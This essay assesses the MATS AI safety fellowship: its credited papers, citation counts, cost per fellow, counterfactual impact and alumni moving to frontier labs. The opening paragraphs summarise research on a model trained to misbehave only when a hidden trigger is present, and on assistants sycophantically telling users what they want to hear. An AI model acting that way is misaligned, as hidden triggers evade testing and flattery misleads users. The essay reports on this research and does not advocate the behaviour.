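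The broader misbehavior didn't appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone can't have been the cause. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to misbehave only when a particular trigger was present, which would make the problem easy to miss in testing. They left a full explanation to future work. MATS credits one of the eight authors, Daniel Tan, as a fellow.

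*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) showed that five leading AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. This seems to be partly because people rating answers are more likely to prefer one that matches their views, and sometimes choose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. MATS credits only one of the paper's 19 authors, Meg Tong, as a fellow.

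### What the totals count

MATS says it has helped produce more than 220 publications with over 19,000 citations. If it counts citations in the usual way, all of the sycophancy paper's citations count toward the total, just as they would if fellows had written the whole paper. The total shows that fellows take part in research that others use, but not how much of that research is due to them, let alone to MATS.

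Dividing credit equally among authors would give MATS a fifth of the credit for the sparse autoencoder paper, an eighth for the one on emergent misalignment and a nineteenth for the one on sycophancy. These shares are probably too low, because Cunningham is first author of his paper and Tan and Tong are second authors of theirs, and in this field those positions usually go to people who did much of the work. But senior researchers with a good idea and a large budget could often have found another capable junior colleague.

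The growth in citations is also hard to interpret. Between autumn 2025 and September 2026, the number of papers nearly doubled, citations more than tripled, and the h-index rose from 32 to 59, meaning 59 papers now have at least 59 citations each. MATS does not explain the increase. Older papers keep collecting citations and AI research is growing fast, but MATS may also have found papers it had missed or begun counting more generously.

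Fellows lead some of the work. Those in the main research phase under Nanda work in pairs, with an hour and a half of his time a week, and he says all recent fellows in that phase have published as joint first authors at a top conference. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026) has three authors, two of whom, including the first, were fellows. It presents a way to tell from a data center's electricity use whether someone is secretly training a large model there. In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

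MATS already lists the authors and fellows for each paper, so it could easily report how many papers have a fellow as first author. That would be more informative than the citation count.

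## The case that programs like MATS cost too much or achieve too little

### What another fellow costs

Adding a fellow to MATS has become more expensive. In 2024, yams, a MATS staff member, wrote on the EA Forum that $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort, which implies a cost of $20,000 to $25,000. In late 2025, Kidd put the cost at $40,800.

Neither Kidd nor yams gave a breakdown, but computing probably explains most of the difference between their figures. MATS now budgets $24,000 for each fellow's computing, which is more than half of Kidd's figure. According to Kidd, stipends were already $30 to $50 an hour in 2024. They would have used up about half of yams's figure or more, leaving little for computing on today's scale.

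Both figures are the cost of adding one fellow, so they leave out most of the staff and other costs that MATS would have anyway. Divided among 200 fellows a year, the two-year award of May 2025 comes to about $59,000 per fellow from Open Philanthropy alone. The $40,800 also doesn't seem to include the extension. Six more months at the same weekly stipend would add $32,500, before any computing costs.

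AI Safety Camp, which runs part-time online research projects, is far cheaper than MATS. Its organizers put the cost at $600 to $3,000 per participant. They commissioned an assessment from the research firm Arb Research, which published it in 2024. Arb looked up the publications of 101 people from three camps and found 21 who had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp. Eight of them had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields, and the camp had plausibly changed their careers.

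Arb therefore assumed that 5 to 10% of participants become researchers because of the camp. With a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 for 100 people, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000. Arb's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 comes from the two middle combinations of budget and rate. A less generous estimate would count only the 4 of 24 survey respondents who called the camp pivotal, and assume that none of the 225 people who didn't respond would have said so. That rate is 1.6%, and with the same budgets each new researcher would cost $37,500 to $187,500.

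Arb also had a conflict of interest, which it disclosed. The camp's organizers paid for the work, and both of Arb's directors had attended the camp. Sam Holton did the investigation independently, but the directors and the organizers commented on a draft. Holton's example of a typical researcher produced by the camp was Gavin Leech, one of Arb's directors.

Taken at face value, Arb's range makes MATS look expensive, since MATS would cost at least $30,000 per researcher even if every additional fellow would otherwise have done something else. Kidd replied that the two programs work at different stages and that some people attend the camp first and MATS later. He thought donors should judge each program by how well it does its own part. Hobbhahn, who did both, called the camp "incredibly cheap" but said it had helped him less than MATS had, which didn't surprise him because the camp was part-time.

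Kidd also argued that the field has a greater shortage of mentors than of money, so giving MATS's budget to independent researchers would achieve much less. One of the camp's organizers mostly agreed, but was less sure that MATS was better than funding researchers who live somewhere cheaper than London or the San Francisco Bay Area. But if mentors are so scarce, their time is a large part of the resources each fellow uses, and the $40,800 cost per fellow doesn't include it.

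### Who would have become a researcher anyway

If 75% of additional fellows would not have become researchers without MATS, the program spends $54,400 for each new researcher it produces. If the share is 25%, the program spends $163,200.

A 2024 survey by the blogger Scott Alexander gives a rough estimate of how much people in the field value an additional researcher. Alexander asked readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking, to compare various goods with a program like MATS graduating one more technical researcher. He kept 50 of the 61 responses. When the good was $1 million for a capable grantmaker, the median answer implied that a researcher was worth $125,000. At that value, expanding MATS breaks even if about 33% of the additional fellows would not have become researchers without it.

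| Cost per fellow | Cost per new researcher if 75% are new | If 25% are new | Break-even share at $125,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22,500 (middle of the 2024 range) | $30,000 | $90,000 | 18% |
| $40,800 (late 2025) | $54,400 | $163,200 | 33% |
| $59,000 (May 2025 award, averaged) | $78,700 | $236,000 | 47% |

The $125,000 figure is shaky because the answers varied widely, and Alexander recommended treating the results as no more than a very rough starting point. Some results look odd, such as the one that equated a five-point improvement in American AI policy with roughly $8.1 million for a grantmaker, or with 13 technical academics. One commenter found this extremely implausible and thought the respondents were overrating the alignment community relative to the US government. The respondents may well have overrated new colleagues too.

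Alexander had also asked about a typical graduate, but a funder deciding whether to expand MATS needs to know about the marginal one. After yams compared the survey's price with the actual cost, another commenter objected that the last person admitted is usually worse than the median. Yams agreed but thought the effect was small, because mentors look for different things and seldom compete for the same applicants, and because one more place often lets MATS take on a mentor it would otherwise have turned away. The other commenter asked why MATS couldn't then improve a cohort by dropping its weakest members. That question is hard to answer, but it makes only a modest difference to the estimate. If the marginal fellow is worth 80% as much as the typical one, the break-even share rises from 33% to 41%.

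Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, thinks quality has fallen a good deal as MATS has grown. In the comments on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he said that the median participant had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that half of the participants couldn't really explain at the end of the program why AI might be an existential risk.

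Kidd said this was wrong. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and he reported that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all gone up. Habryka replied that he would expect the acceptance rate to fall if more people were applying for the credential. A fellow who attended the fourth and eighth cohorts thought quality had gone down slightly, but said that the fourth had more very incompetent people and that most of the eighth were worried about existential risk.

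Kidd and Habryka want different things from a fellow. Kidd agreed that mentors increasingly look for people who are good at running experiments and care less about their knowledge of AI safety strategy, but he thinks this is good. A funder who sides with Habryka should give less weight to the rising test scores.

The break-even calculation unfairly gives MATS no credit for helping people who would have become researchers anyway. Kidd says much of the program's impact comes from getting such people up to speed sooner. Suppose MATS brings a career forward by six months. Arb estimated that a year of an independent researcher's work costs charitable funders about $80,000, so somebody would have to pay $40,000 for those six months on top of the $40,800 for MATS. If donors pay both, the work would have to be worth about twice the salary for them to break even. If a company or a government pays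 the salary, the work would only have to be worth about as much as the salary.

The best way to estimate the share would be to compare fellows with applicants MATS narrowly rejected. Mentors choose their own fellows, so each mentor's fellows could be compared with the applicant that mentor ranked next. There should be plenty of suitable applicants, since Kidd has said that many of those rejected are already very good researchers or engineers.

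Kidd has suggested tracking the graduates of several training programs over time. That would be useful, but it couldn't easily separate how much a program helps people from how well it selects them. He also supports a "GiveWell for AI safety", named after the charity evaluator, and says he would fund one if that didn't create an obvious conflict of interest.

Modeling is a poor substitute for this kind of data. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, estimated how many years of good research various student programs produced per million dollars. Its estimate for one program, the Atlas Fellowship, rose from 39 to 340 when it adjusted for participants' ability and choice of topic, then fell to 4.7 after the remaining adjustments.

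### Training staff for the frontier labs

Kidd estimated in late 2025 that 22% of alumni were working on AI safety at for-profit companies, not all of them frontier labs, and that about 2% were working on capabilities at frontier labs. If these shares apply to all 446 alumni at the time, they represent roughly 100 and 9 people, respectively.

One commenter said a skeptic might see MATS as mainly recruiting and training people for the labs, and might question why scarce charitable money should make hiring easier for some of the richest companies in the world. Someone who thinks safety jobs at for-profit companies are worth nothing would subtract the 22% in those jobs from the roughly 80% of alumni in AI safety, which still leaves a majority of about 58%.

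Habryka thinks safety jobs at labs can do harm. He argues that they put researchers under pressure to understate how hard alignment is, and that this has greatly set back the field's efforts to demonstrate the difficulty. Kidd disagrees and would like more people working on safety at both Anthropic and nonprofits.

Another concern is how many alumni make AI more powerful. In a comment on Bergal's post, someone writing for MATS said that alumni in safety roles outnumbered those in capabilities roles by eight to one. If about 80% are in safety, that ratio implies about 10% are in capabilities, far more than the 1.4% in the 2024 survey. The higher figure may include ordinary machine-learning jobs outside the frontier labs, but MATS should explain the difference.

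The same person thought that one new safety researcher could offset about 100 new capabilities researchers, or perhaps only 10, because far fewer people work on safety and each addition matters more. A ratio of eight to one looks excellent by either estimate. But the calculation assumes that safety work doesn't speed up capabilities. Another commenter doubted this, because making today's models more reliable can also help companies build stronger ones.

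In the discussion of Kidd's post, a former recruiter for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, described helping at its workshops from 2018 to 2020. The recruiter said the person they most clearly influenced was a participant who at first seemed uninterested in AI safety and then decided to work on it, but a few months later took a job in capabilities at OpenAI. Kidd accepted that companies MATS alumni join today might later look much worse, and wasn't sure what to do about it beyond encouraging people to think carefully about their careers.

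The argument over lab jobs became more heated in October 2026, when Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He acknowledged that employees have real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to try to build safe AI, and he wrote that it lacked time and "people like you".

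Joe Benton's *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) made a similar case a month earlier. Benton, who was about to join the independent evaluator METR, wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) describes a move in the opposite direction. Carlsmith left MATS's main funder after almost seven years to help shape the character of Anthropic's models. Moves like his are one reason critics worry that the funder and the labs think too much alike.

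Nicholas Decker's *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) disputes the idea that safety-minded people should resign at once and that companies should stop whether or not their rivals do. Decker argues that a company can take costly precautions only while it is ahead, and that if the leaders stopped, others would catch up and take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company that was hiring engineers, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it. His argument is a better defense of companies that stay in the race than of any one safety job, since a single resignation won't stop a company.

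Employees can also push for change without leaving. In a July 2026 letter, researchers at the labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, according to Fortune (2026). It is too early to tell whether the letter achieved much.

For MATS, Bengio's argument mainly affects where fellows should go next. LawZero and METR need trained researchers too, and somebody has to train them.

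### Whether the field needs more researchers

If most alignment research is useless, the cost of a researcher hardly matters. One commenter on Bergal's post came close to this view. They thought that people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand AI and what is at stake, and little through research, though they added that most work in any field is useless.

A commenter named Jeremy made a similar criticism of MATS itself in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*. He wrote that MATS had replaced nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment with people working on "useless but easy problems". Kidd replied that this referred to two mentors, that he considered their research important, and that a committee of experts had informed the decision. Jeremy then conceded that he had offered no argument and called MATS the most impressively well-run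 organization he had come across. He still didn't think deferring to a committee was a good excuse.

A MATS mentor in the same discussion was less critical, but found most of the projects at a recent poster session shallow. The mentor suspected that the program's incentives were partly to blame, because fellows' careers benefit most from work that is easy to show to others. For the next cohort, the mentor had chosen people who would be happy to sit and think for three months.

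Another worry is that new researchers will arrive too late. One commenter on Bergal's post expected AI to outperform the best human experts in 2028. They guessed that half of the people who started on AI safety over the following year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and said they would already give less priority to recruiting beginners. They thought this argument was much weaker for policy and communications.

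Bergal thinks newcomers become useful quickly enough that the objection applies mainly to programs for high school students. Another commenter pointed out that newcomers can use AI to learn faster and fill gaps in their knowledge.

MATS is better placed here than most programs because its fellows do research from the start. But fellows who finished the autumn 2026 program on December 4 and stay for the extension won't be done until between about June and December 2027. If the 2028 forecast is right, most of their useful research will have to happen while they are still at MATS, so the quality of their projects would matter more than where alumni end up.

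Kidd himself thinks the field also has too few people starting organizations and training programs. His *AI safety undervalues founders* reports that applications from mentors were growing 2.2-fold a year and those from fellows 1.8-fold, while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. If he is right, admitting more fellows without creating more places for them to work would mostly increase competition for existing jobs.

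After months of working on the question, yams reported that the heads of safety organizations still wanted more researchers than people in any other role. Many said they would like about 50 people to run experiments, 10 to manage them, and one or two to come up with new research directions. However, each manager makes it possible to hire 5 to 10 researchers, so a lack of managers can hold up the hiring of researchers. Kidd expects AI to take over some of the experimental work, which would make managers and people with original ideas even more valuable.

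Nanda opposes loudly encouraging junior people to start AI safety organizations. He thinks starting a good one is very hard without experience in the field, because founders constantly have to make difficult judgments with no mentor to defer to. Habryka expects that many young founders would end up selling training material to the labs.

MATS's track for founders and field-builders may make little difference to how many alumni found something. A tenth of alumni had done so before the track existed, when Kidd's only help was a short talk in each program and an offer to chat. He thinks most of them were interested in founding something before they came to MATS.
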